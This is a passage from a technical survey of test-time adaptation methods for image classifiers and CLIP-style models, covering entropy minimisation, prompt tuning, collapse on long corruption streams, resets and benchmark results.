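| No adaptation | 1 | 76.7% | 63.9% | 49.4% | 52.3% | 73.9% |
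| Averaging over copies | 1 | 77.9% | 61.3% | 53.0% | 49.0% | 68.9% |
| Single-image statistics | 1 | 71.4% | 61.1% | 48.0% | 51.1% | 74.4% |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9% | 58.8% | 40.6% | 43.8% | 69.8% |
| Tent, online | batches of 64 | 54.4% | 57.7% | 46.8% | 50.7% | 82.1% |

The ResNet-50 improved far more when Tent adapted it to a long stream of images with the same corruption than when MEMO adapted it to augmented copies of a single image. On ImageNet-A, whose photographs share no corruption, Tent made RVT worse, while MEMO improved it. MEMO's results were among the best for single-image adaptation in 2021, but models with large-scale pretraining have since surpassed them.

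Learning from the copies with MEMO did not always beat averaging over them. On CIFAR-10-C, across all five severities, the error was 22.5% without adaptation, 19.9% with averaging and 19.6% with MEMO. On ImageNet-A, averaging was slightly better than MEMO for RVT, but for a larger network pretrained on Instagram images, MEMO reduced the error from 54.9% to 43.2%, while averaging reduced it only to 49.1%.

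Penalizing disagreement among the copies contributed little. When Zhang and colleagues replaced marginal entropy with the average entropy of the copies, RVT's error on ImageNet-C rose from 40.6% to 41.2%, while its error on ImageNet-A fell by 0.1 points. Removing the copies mattered much more. A step that minimized entropy on the unaltered image alone gave an error of 47.9% on ImageNet-C.

On the ResNet-50, MEMO took 0.97 seconds per image with 64 copies and 0.10 seconds with four. With many copies, producing them took most of the time. *Feature Augmentation based Test-Time Adaptation* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by altering features inside the network instead of pixels. It randomly rescales and shifts the features near the end of the network, so only the last layers have to run twice, and trains the network to predict the same class from the altered features as from the unaltered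 ones. The method adapts on batches and supplements methods that keep only confident images. Added to EATA, it raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 45.4% to 50.7% for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, and by 0.4 points for one with batch normalisation.

### Test-time prompt tuning

CLIP, the model trained on captioned web images, needs no classifier layer. One encoder turns an image into a vector v, and another turns a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector t of the same length. The probability of class c is

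p(c | x) = exp(v·t_c / τ) / Σ_k exp(v·t_k / τ)

where t_c comes from the sentence for class c and τ is a temperature. The wording of the sentence affects the result, so people used to write many versions by hand.

In *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) adapt the text prompt to each test image. The text encoder represents the starting prompt, "a photo of a", as four vectors, and only these change. The method makes 63 random crops of the image, adds the original, and computes a prediction for each of the 64. It keeps the 10% of predictions with the lowest entropy, takes one gradient step to reduce the entropy of their average, and classifies the image with the new prompt. It then resets the prompt to "a photo of a" for the next image.

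The method uses this *confidence selection* because a random crop may miss the object. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, tuning the prompt on all copies raised average accuracy on ImageNet and four variants from 44.2% to 45.9%, and selection raised it to 47.3%. Shu and colleagues also tried updating the whole model, the text encoder or the image encoder instead of the prompt. Updating the prompt helped most and updating the image encoder helped least, probably because doing so distorts the pretrained features.

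On the larger ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, test-time prompt tuning raised average accuracy on the four variants from 57.2% to 60.8%. The gain was largest on ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.8%. Averaging the text vectors of 80 hand-written prompts, without any adaptation, gave 59.4% across the four variants. CoOp, which learns one fixed prompt from 16 labelled images per ImageNet class, averaged 59.3%. Test-time prompt tuning reached 62.8% when it started from CoOp's prompt.

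### Is the gradient step necessary?

In *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024) argued that most of this benefit is available without optimisation.

First, minimising marginal entropy rarely changes which class is most probable in the averaged prediction, as the gradient above suggests. They prove that the most probable class stays the same if the entropy falls to its minimum and that class does not lose too much probability in the process. A single step does not reach that minimum, so their count is better evidence than the proof. They found that prompt tuning left the most probable class unchanged for 91% to 97% of images, depending on the dataset.

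Second, the averaged prediction should be more accurate than a single one. If five independent predictions are each wrong 30% of the time on a two-class problem, their majority vote is wrong only 16% of the time. If both steps hold, tuning the prompt and then classifying one image is no better than using the average the method already computed.

Third, the average is less reliable than it could be, because CLIP is overconfident on crops. Suppose three crops receive the probabilities (0.99, 0.01), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.6). The average is higher for the first class, although the second class scores higher on two of the three crops. The proposed method, ZERO, therefore makes 64 views, keeps the most confident 30%, and outputs the most common prediction among them. The name refers to the softmax temperature, which at zero turns each prediction into a single vote.

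The table gives the accuracies that Farina and colleagues report for CLIP ViT-B/16. The last column is the average over ten specialised datasets, including flowers, cars, textures and satellite images.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one prompt | 66.7% | 47.9% | 60.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% | 63.6% |
| CLIP, many prompts | 68.3% | 49.9% | 61.9% | 77.7% | 48.2% | 65.2% |
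| Prompt tuning | 69.0% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 47.9% | 64.8% |
| ZERO | 69.3% | 59.6% | 64.2% | 77.2% | 48.4% | 64.2% |
| ZERO, many prompts | 71.2% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 80.8% | 50.6% | 65.5% |

ZERO took 0.06 seconds and 1.4 gigabytes of memory per image, compared with 0.57 seconds and 17.7 gigabytes for prompt tuning. Prompt tuning has to pass gradients through the text encoder for every class, which takes a lot of time and memory with 1,000 classes.

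The argument is weakest in assuming that the votes are independent. Crops of one picture share its lighting, viewpoint and background, so the model may make the same mistake on all of them. Farina and colleagues acknowledge this, but their experiment on the second step does not test it, because they pooled predictions for different images of the same class, not for crops of one image. The vote also fails if the model is much worse on crops than on whole images. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, ZERO lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 34.3%, while prompt tuning gave 42.9%.

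Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, reran both methods with the same model, prompt and alterations. With CLIP's ResNet-50, ZERO averaged 47.5% on ImageNet and its variants, against 47.2% for prompt tuning. On the specialised datasets, ZERO scored 55.8%, no better than unadapted CLIP, while prompt tuning scored 57.8%. With SigLIP, a similar model with a different training loss, ZERO was 3.6 points ahead on the ImageNet sets and 2.7 behind on the specialised ones. The claim that the gradient step is unnecessary therefore holds for photographs and drawings of ImageNet classes, but not across the other datasets. ZERO's tenfold speed advantage also shrank, to 384 seconds per 1,000 images against 442 for prompt tuning, though it still used less memory.

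### Accuracy, calibration and cost in 2025

Sheng and colleagues compared 15 adaptation methods in this way. They measured accuracy and *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a model is 90% confident in a group of predictions and about 70% of them are right, that group's gap is about 20 points. The table gives accuracy and calibration error for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and time and memory for the ViT-B/16 version. The last three methods store information about earlier test images.

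| Method | ImageNet sets | Specialised sets | Calibration error, specialised sets | Seconds per 1,000 images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.2% | 55.8% | 5.7% | 71 | 1.4 GB |
| Prompt tuning | 47.2% | 57.8% | 11.3% | 442 | 14.7 GB |
| C-TPT | 46.2% | 57.4% | 6.6% | 442 | 14.7 GB |
| MTA | 47.2% | 56.8% | 12.2% | 124 | 1.5 GB |
| ZERO | 47.5% | 55.8% | not applicable | 384 | 1.6 GB |
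| TDA | 45.8% | 58.1% | 9.2% | 74 | 1.4 GB |
| BoostAdapter | 48.1% | 58.6% | 17.3% | 188 | 1.7 GB |
| ECALP | 46.1% | 59.4% | 32.2% | 78 | 1.4 GB |

None of the later single-image methods in the table is clearly better than prompt tuning. *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024) introduced MTA, which weights the views by how closely their features cluster, so outlying crops have little influence. MTA needs no gradients, so its main benefit is that it takes less computation.

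Every method with a measurable confidence was worse calibrated than CLIP. Lowering entropy raises confidence whether or not the prediction is right, so confidence becomes a less reliable sign of when the model is unsure. C-TPT limits this by favouring prompts that spread the classes' text vectors further apart, which is associated with lower calibration error. It lost about 0.4 points of accuracy on the specialised sets and kept the calibration error within a point of CLIP's. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) applies temperature scaling to prompt tuning. A higher temperature lowers confidence without changing the predicted class, but the right value must be found without labels from the target.

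Voting made CLIP harder to fool. On images altered to mislead the unadapted ViT-B/16 model, average accuracy was 1.8% for CLIP, 1.9% for prompt tuning and 37.7% for ZERO. The test did not cover attackers who know about the vote and design images against it.

### Storing earlier predictions

TDA, BoostAdapter and ECALP classify one image at a time but also use the earlier ones. TDA keeps a small *cache* for each class, containing the features of test images that CLIP assigned to that class with high confidence. It compares a new image's features with the stored ones and raises the scores of the classes whose images are most similar. Suppose CLIP scores a picture 2.0 for "dog" and 1.8 for "cat", and the cache adds 0.1 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat". The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the prediction changes to "cat" without any change to the model's parameters. A second cache holds images that CLIP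 classified less confidently. BoostAdapter also adds crops of the current image to the cache if CLIP classifies them confidently. ECALP links test images and class descriptions in a graph and passes labels between similar ones.

Caches and crops help in different situations. On EuroSAT, which has only ten classes, TDA raised the accuracy of the ResNet-50 model from 23.7% to 31.2%, while ZERO lowered it to 22.1%. On ImageNet-A, whose images have little in common, TDA gained one point and ZERO gained eight. BoostAdapter, which uses both caches and crops, reached 32.5% on EuroSAT and 29.2% on ImageNet-A, close to the better of the two methods on each dataset.

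A cache built from the test stream can also store misleading examples. When Sheng and colleagues mixed manipulated images into the EuroSAT stream, TDA's accuracy on the ordinary images fell from 33.3% to 23.1%, which is CLIP's accuracy without adaptation. They suspect that some methods stored the manipulated images as good examples. In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) found that many methods also lose some of CLIP's original robustness when a batch contains only a few of the possible classes or when the images do not arrive in random order. Single-image methods avoid both problems because they keep nothing from earlier images, but for the same reason they cannot adapt when one class becomes more common.

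### When an alteration changes the answer

All the single-image methods assume that the chosen alterations leave the right answer unchanged, and the test image cannot confirm this.

The assumption can fail with handwritten digits. Suppose half of the copies of a "6" are upside down. The model gives the upright copies a probability of 0.8 for "6" and 0.15 for "9", and the inverted copies 0.03 for "6" and 0.95 for "9". Each prediction is reasonable for its copy, but the averages are about 0.42 for "6" and 0.55 for "9", so lowering the marginal entropy pushes the model towards "9" for the original image too. This push gets stronger as the model gets better at recognising an inverted six as a nine.

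Confidence selection does not solve this, because the model is most confident on the misleading copies. Crops can cause the same problem. In a photograph of a dog on a sofa, a crop that shows only the sofa may produce a confident and accurate prediction of "sofa", and the method will keep that crop.

Whether recolouring an image helps or harms adaptation depends on the task. If a model grades tomatoes as ripe or unripe, recolouring a red tomato green should change its answer, but minimising the marginal entropy pushes the two predictions to agree, which trains the model to rely less on colour. Relying less on colour would help in ColoredMNIST, where colour misleads the model.

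## From 2022: long test streams, collapse and its causes

Single-image methods reset the model for every input, so mistakes cannot build up, but the model also learns nothing from the stream. Tent learns from the stream, but its early tests restored the original model before each new corruption. A deployed model gets no signal that the corruption has changed, for example from fog to snow. In 2022, two groups tested Tent without these resets, and its gains turned into large losses.

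Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, fed a network all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C one after another. Tent had a lower error than the unadapted network on the first corruption, Gaussian noise (37.2% against 73.0%), but a higher error on the seventh, zoom blur (48.5% against 28.8%), and on the last, JPEG compression (90.4% against 41.2%). Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, used a similar stream from ImageNet-C. After three corruption types, Tent's accuracy fell rapidly, eventually to 0%, on both clean and corrupted images.

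In long runs, wrong predictions produce wrong updates, which produce more wrong predictions (*error accumulation*). The updates also overwrite what the model learned from labelled data (*forgetting*), so it may do badly even when easy images return. Real streams are harder still because their inputs arrive in a correlated order. A camera shows the same few objects for many frames, whereas the benchmarks had shuffled their images.

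### Batches that contain a single class

Test normalisation fails when the images in a batch share a class, even if the data have not shifted. Suppose a channel has values around −1 for one class and around +1 for the other, and the stored mean and standard deviation of 0 and 1 are correct. A batch of three images from the second class has the values 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.245, so test normalisation turns the values into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Subtracting the batch mean has removed the signal for the class the images share. The first image now has a value typical of the wrong class, and the second has a value that favours neither class.

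Entropy minimisation adds to the damage. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, sorted the test images by class. Each batch then pushes the class boundary away from that batch's images. After a few batches of one class, the boundary can lie beyond the other class's cluster, so the model assigns the other class's images to the first class when they arrive. In one experiment, entropy fell steadily at all three learning rates, but accuracy collapsed at two of them, a difference nobody could have detected without labels.

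Choosing a good learning rate in advance doesn't solve this. Boudiaf and colleagues built 12 test scenarios from different shifts, class proportions and orders of arrival, tuned Tent on each one and used those settings on the others. In the worst case, accuracy fell 66 points below the unadapted model's. When they chose settings for the best average over many scenarios, the existing methods did no better than not adapting.

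Their own method, LAME, leaves the model untouched and corrects only its outputs. It finds each image's nearest neighbours within the batch, by the similarity of their features, and repeatedly updates the class probabilities z:

z_i(c) ∝ q_i(c) · exp( Σ_j w_ij z_j(c) )

Here q_i is the model's original prediction for image i and w_ij is the similarity of images i and j. Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.45 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog", and it has two neighbours, each with a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.9 for "cat". The new score for "cat" is 0.45 · e^1.8 = 2.72 and for "dog" 0.55 · e^0.2 = 0.67, so the probability of "cat" rises to 0.80. A correlated stream helps this method because neighbouring images usually share a class. LAME needs about half the time and memory of methods that update the network. Because it leaves the network unchanged, it cannot collapse over time, but it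 also learns nothing from one batch to the next and cannot repair features that a corruption has badly distorted.

Two other methods keep updating the network but change what it learns from. NOTE (2022), by Taesik Gong and colleagues, stores a small memory of test images balanced by predicted class. If the memory holds 32 cats and 32 dogs and another cat arrives, it can only replace a stored cat, so a thousand cats in a row leave the balance unchanged. NOTE also normalises each image with the stored statistics unless the image's own statistics differ from them by more than chance would explain. RoTTA (2023), by Longhui Yuan and colleagues, also removes old and uncertain images from its memory, and updates its normalisation statistics slowly over many batches.

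A balanced memory can fail because it relies on the model's own labels. A model that mistakes many dogs for cats will store those dogs as cats. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) repeated the 15 corruptions 20 times in a row in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*. On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA reached 82.3% accuracy, against 56.5% for the unadapted model. On ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, RoTTA reached only 13.2%, below the unadapted model's 18.0%.

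The number of classes also affects how much correlation matters. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, compared more than a dozen methods on ImageNet-C in shuffled and class-correlated order, and no method's accuracy differed by more than 0.7 points between the two. A batch drawn from 1,000 classes probably stays fairly mixed at that level of correlation. On CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes, Sójka and colleagues found that accuracy dropped as the correlation grew.

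### CoTTA: an averaged teacher and restored weights

CoTTA, the method in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, addresses error accumulation and forgetting separately. It keeps two copies of the model, a student and a teacher, and processes each batch as follows:

1. The teacher predicts the classes. If the original model is unsure about the images, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 altered copies.
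2. The student takes a gradient step towards the teacher's predictions, changing all its weights.
3. The teacher moves slightly towards the student: θ_teacher ← α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_student, with α typically 0.999.
4. Each weight of the student has a 1% chance of returning to its original value.

The averaged teacher changes more slowly than the student, and its labels often contain fewer errors. Random restoration limits how far any weight can drift. With a 1% chance of restoration per step, a weight returns to its starting value every 100 steps on average.

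On CIFAR-10-C, Tent without resets had an error of 20.7%, slightly worse than the 20.4% from test statistics alone. CoTTA's averaged teacher lowered the error to 18.3%, adding the altered copies lowered it to 17.4%, and adding the restoration lowered it to 16.2%. Resetting Tent at the start of each corruption, which requires knowing when each one begins, lowered its error only to 18.6%. In another test, a street-scene model went through fog, night, rain and snow ten times. Tent's score on night scenes fell from 40.2 in the first round to 29.8 in the last, while CoTTA's went from 41.2 to 41.0.

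### EATA and SAR: fewer bad updates

EATA, the method of Niu and colleagues, changes only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, as Tent does, but learns from fewer images. It drops images whose entropy exceeds 40% of the maximum (a threshold of 2.76 nats for 1,000 classes) and gives more weight to the remaining images with lower entropy. It also drops images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones, since they would produce much the same gradient. Under heavy Gaussian noise on ImageNet, the first filter cut the error from 71.6% to 65.7%, and the second cut it further to 65.0%. Together they cut the number of images needing a gradient from 50,000 to about 19,000.

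A penalty then protects the weights that matter for the original task:

entropy loss + β Σ_i ω_i (θ_i − θ_i°)²

where θ_i° is the original value of a parameter. The importance ω_i is the average squared gradient of the classification loss, measured once beforehand on a small set of unlabelled images from the source distribution, with the model's own predictions as labels. If a small change in a parameter strongly affects those predictions, moving that parameter is expensive. About 500 such images were enough, but someone has to obtain them.

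With the penalty, the model kept nearly all of its accuracy on clean images throughout the stream. On a random mixture of all 15 corruptions at the highest severity, EATA reached 26.6% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model and 2.3% for Tent. EATA still needs batches, since both Tent and EATA's filtering scored 0.1% with one image at a time, although a sliding window of the last 64 images restored accuracy to about 30%.

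SAR, which Niu's group published in 2023, also drops high-entropy images. It then looks for *flat minima*, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, to limit the harm a single noisy update can do. To find them, it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. SAR restores the original model when the adapted model's predictions become extremely confident, a typical symptom of collapse.

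### RDumb: resetting at fixed intervals

These methods looked stable on streams of 750,000 images, the length of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in a row. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) suspected that such streams were too short and too uneven to show long-run behavior, so they built Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images per run.

CCC applies two corruptions to every image. One weakens in steps of a quarter of a severity level while the other strengthens, as when fog turns to rain. The researchers measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on each combination, using 463 million corrupted images. They chose paths between corruptions that kept this accuracy roughly constant, at about 34%, 17% or 2% for the three levels of difficulty. Changes in a method's accuracy over time are therefore not due to some corruptions being harder. Each level has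 nine runs, covering three speeds of change and three orders of corruptions.

The table gives the average accuracy of a ResNet-50. ETA is EATA without the penalty on weight changes.

| Method | ImageNet-C in a row | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Test statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
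| Robust pseudo-labels | 21.8% | 7.5% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Conjugate pseudo-labels | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Press and colleagues define collapse as performing worse than the unadapted model. By that definition, CoTTA and ETA collapsed on CCC but not on the shorter stream. Every earlier method that learned from the stream, except EATA, did worse on CCC as a whole than recomputing the normalisation statistics, which involves no learning. EATA also collapsed when the model was a vision transformer, reaching 38.5% accuracy on medium CCC, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb.

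RDumb is ETA with the original model restored every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. This works because ETA learns quickly and decays slowly. On held-out corruptions it reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps, so it recovers quickly after each reset. The exact interval hardly mattered on the data used for tuning, where accuracy was between 46.0% and 46.7% for intervals of 500 to 2,000 steps.

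RDumb beat every other method on all the ResNet-50 benchmarks. Its lead was slightly less consistent across nine architectures on the medium and hard levels of CCC. EATA was ahead on a few, and on the hard level one transformer did better with no adaptation (9.3%) than with RDumb (8.0%). Still, resetting the model at regular intervals had matched or beaten methods developed over several years to retain what a model learns without collapse.

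### Partial resets and frozen teachers

RDumb resets the model on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well it is performing. Lim and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially after each reset, mainly because the model loses everything it has learned during adaptation and needs time to recover.

Their alternative, ASR, varies when it resets and how much of the model it resets. For each batch, it averages the raw scores over the images, applies softmax, and measures how concentrated the result is on a few classes. If the concentration exceeds its running average, ASR restores the original values of the layers nearest the output, where earlier work found that damage from wrong labels begins. It resets more layers when the excess is larger. A penalty like EATA's then pulls important weights back towards values learned from earlier test data.

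On the hard level of CCC, ETA reached 17.1% accuracy with ASR, 9.8% with RDumb's resets and 0.3% with no resets. On the easy level, the figures were 51.2%, 49.5% and 43.2%. When Lim and colleagues replaced ASR's timing with a fixed interval, average accuracy over the three levels fell from 38.3% to 35.9%. When they made every reset cover the whole network, it fell to 35.4%. The detector is also sensitive to what it averages. When they averaged probabilities instead of raw scores, accuracy on the hard level dropped to 0.69%. They tuned ASR on a small held-out part of the hard level, where its gains are largest.

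When one class really does dominate a batch, ASR wrongly detects the start of a collapse. Lim and colleagues argue that these false alarms do little harm, since a skewed batch would have produced a biased update anyway. In their test, a lower threshold caused more false alarms but improved accuracy.

Sójka and colleagues studied the averaged teacher that many methods adopted after CoTTA. After n steps, the original weights make up a fraction α^n of this teacher. With α = 0.999, that is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000, while a CCC run lasts about 117,000 steps. By then the teacher is an average of past students, including their mistakes, and it supplies the labels for the next student.

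They froze the teacher by setting α to 1 and took the final predictions from the student. With CoTTA's training loss alone, accuracy on CCC was 1.6% with the averaged teacher and 27.2% with the frozen one. The student can still learn from a frozen teacher because it has to match the teacher across differently altered views of the same image. But a frozen teacher also limits a good student. On the 20-fold repetition of ImageNet-C, it lowered the full CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. In their comparison over five long streams, RDumb still had the highest average accuracy with batches of 64, at 53.3%, but a frozen-teacher method was ahead with batches of 10.

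Updating only a small part of the network can also limit drift. *The Golden Subspace* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents GOLD, which freezes the feature extractor and learns mainly 64 scaling factors for the directions in feature space that most affect the classifier. GOLD requires the average features of each class, computed from the source data before deployment.

### Why entropy minimisation fails in the end

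An explanation of collapse also has to cover why the same loss helps at first. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested the usual account, that correctly classified images pull the others toward the right classes. They removed every image that the unadapted model had classified correctly, 45% of a set with Gaussian noise, and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on held-out images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when Tent used all the images. It rose by 7.9 points even when they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses.

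They then followed the features of the test images over 50,000 steps, using 16 broad classes. Entropy minimisation made the clusters tighter in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. Accuracy rose at first, while the clusters stayed near the average features of the training images. The clusters later drifted away, and the further they drifted, the more accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.79). The classifier is frozen and still fits the features of the training images, so tight clusters don't help if they are in the wrong place. Measuring the drift requires training images, so the researchers also estimate accuracy from how many predictions change during entropy minimisation.

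This seems to contradict EATA, which filters out high-entropy images because they can hurt adaptation. The two findings are compatible if uncertain images carry a useful signal that is weaker and noisier than that of confident ones. Filtering would then improve early updates without preventing later drift, which would fit ETA's good start and eventual collapse on CCC.

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace some collapses to a problem that exists before adaptation starts. A distribution shift can move one class's features across the fixed decision boundary into another class's region, where the two clusters merge. The model then predicts the second class too often, and entropy minimisation tightens the merged cluster on the wrong side of the boundary. The table gives the share of images that the model assigned to the class it predicted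 most often. The first two rows are for tissue samples from hospitals that did not supply the training data.

| Test data | Favoured class | True share | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Adaptation moved the predictions towards the true proportions when the bias was mild, but removed the other classes almost completely when it was strong. The fog result was for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. In the comparison by Nguyen Phuong and colleagues, Tent had reduced the accuracy of this kind of network in fog to 1.3%. The earlier example of four images that all push a shift upwards is a small version of the same process.

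Their remedy, DSBR, divides each image's entropy loss by the number of classes times the predicted class's share of recent predictions. At hospital 5, images that the model calls normal would have a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59 and the others a weight of 3.33, so both groups would contribute equally. DSBR stabilised adaptation on four medical datasets and on ImageNet-C. Equal contributions are a reasonable goal when the classes are equally common. But in a screening programme where 1% of samples contain a tumour, a correct model would also predict "normal" most of the time. DSBR would still give half the total weight to the few "tumour" predictions, including the false ones.

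According to DeYO, the problem is *spurious features*, which correlated with a class in training but do not define it, such as the colour that misled Tent on ColoredMNIST. Lowering the entropy strengthens a model's reliance on them. DeYO's shuffling test excludes images whose predictions rest on such features. For example, if rearranging an image's patches lowers the probability of "cow" only from 0.9 to 0.85, the model may have needed only the grass texture, so the test excludes the image. A model can rely increasingly on colour while its predictions remain spread over all the classes, so neither a reset triggered by concentrated predictions nor DSBR's weights would correct this.

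The entropy value alone doesn't show which of these things has happened. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO five times on images with zoom blur, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropies lay between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy was the second least accurate. Confidence in any class lowers the loss, so many sets of parameters reach about the same loss. Their method therefore adapts several copies of the normalisation parameters at once, pushes the copies to respond differently to changes in the input, and averages their predictions. This added 1 to 4 points across their difficult settings but requires running several models.

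These explanations apply at different points in the process. Underspecification is a property of the loss and is always present. Spurious features and merged clusters help determine which of the loss's many solutions a model moves towards, and drift away from the training features is how the failure appears later. The evidence for an initial bias is the most useful in practice because it helps identify shifts that are dangerous from the start. It is less informative about streams such as CCC, where a model adapts well for a long time before it fails. A stream with many shifts may eventually include one that pushes the predictions far enough out of balance to cause collapse, but none of these experiments tests that.

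### ZeroSiam: two different outputs from one network

Entropy can also be lowered without learning anything about the images, either by scaling up the scores or by favouring one class for every input. Doubling the scores 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0, for example, cuts the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 without changing the predicted class. *RDumb* reports that the weights kept growing during adaptation, both in a small mathematical model of Tent and in a real network, but the sharp growth came only after accuracy had collapsed, too late to serve as a warning.

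Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, try to direct these shortcuts into a part of the network where they do little harm. They insert a small linear layer h, the *predictor*, in front of the classifier g. It starts as the identity, so it initially changes nothing. From the features z of an image, the network computes two outputs, p_o = softmax(g(h(z))) and p_r = softmax(g(z)). The loss is

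H(p_o) + D(p_o, p_r)

where H is the entropy and D is a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs. A stop-gradient treats p_r as a constant in the second term, so the loss cannot shrink by moving p_r towards p_o.

A simple layer can quickly learn simple shortcuts, such as inflating all scores. When it does, p_o moves away from p_r, and the second term counteracts this. In a test on snowy images, the size of the scores rose rapidly under Tent but soon levelled off under ZeroSiam. The predictor also moved further from the identity on streams with more unequal classes, where shortcuts are more likely. ZeroSiam needs no altered copies or second pass through the network.

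Both terms would still be zero if the two outputs put all their probability on the same class, so the loss alone does not rule out collapse. The training process protects against it. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training settles at a point where some entropy remains.

### Streams that change gradually

Theoretical results for self-training are more favourable when the stream changes in small steps. In 2020, Ananya Kumar, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang analysed *gradual self-training*, in which a model labels unlabelled data from a slightly changed domain, a new model trains on those labels, and the procedure repeats on the next domain.

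In the earlier example of two clusters that rotate by 90 degrees, unlabelled data from the end point could not show whether the cats were at the top or the bottom. If the learner also sees the clusters after every 10 degrees of rotation, the old boundary still separates them after the first step. Every label it assigns is therefore right, and a new boundary fitted to those labels turns with the clusters. After nine such steps, the model still classifies the cats correctly. The intermediate data show the direction of rotation, which cannot be determined from the end points alone.

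The condition is that consecutive shifts be small. Let ρ be the furthest that any example of a class moves between one domain and the next, and let R be the largest allowed length of a linear classifier's weight vector. A move of ρ changes the classifier's score by at most ρR. If ρR is below 1, an example with a margin of at least 1 keeps its correct label. Kumar, Ma and Liang proved that one round then gives

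new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · old loss + lowest possible loss on the new domain + sampling error

where the loss counts examples inside the margin as partly wrong. The class proportions must stay the same. The classifier also needs the limit on its weights, even with unlimited data. Without it, a model that already fits its own labels has no reason to change.

The guarantee weakens with every step. If ρR is 0.2, the error bound grows by a factor of 2.5 per step, or almost 100 after five steps. In 2022, Haoxiang Wang, Bo Li and Han Zhao replaced this exponential growth with a bound that grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Even so, the theory covers only a limited number of steps and does not guarantee stability on an endless stream.

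In experiments, gradual change in the test data has not been enough to keep adaptation methods from failing. Wang and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10-C in which the severity rose and fell step by step and the corruption type changed only at the lowest severity. The error was 10.4% for CoTTA, 30.7% for Tent and 24.8% without adaptation. CCC also changes in small steps, and most methods collapsed on it.

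## From 2021: tests of whether the gains hold outside the standard benchmarks

Researchers who propose a method usually also choose the data, settings and time limit for testing it. From 2021, several groups tested existing methods under conditions closer to real use. They used natural shifts, settings chosen without labels, streams where new data keeps arriving while a slow method is still running, and streams where some classes appear more often than others.

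### Hospitals, wildlife cameras and satellite images

WILDS is a collection of datasets whose shifts come from the way people gather data. Its tasks include finding tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no labelled training images, naming the animals in pictures from new wildlife cameras, and classifying land use in satellite images taken after the training period. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets and tested whether these examples help.

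The methods in this test use the unlabelled data during training, so the test doesn't directly measure test-time adaptation. But their task is easier than that of test-time methods, because they keep the source labels and see a large unlabelled sample in advance. Two of them, FixMatch and Noisy Student, are forms of self-training. FixMatch labels a lightly altered image, trains on a heavily altered copy and renews its labels in every batch. Noisy Student trains a teacher to completion and replaces its labels only a few times. SwAV pretrains a network on the unlabelled images by grouping their features into clusters, then fine-tunes it on the source labels.

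Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method on labelled examples from domains outside the source and target. The table gives results on the target domains. The wildlife score is F1 averaged over species, and F1 penalises both missed and false identifications.

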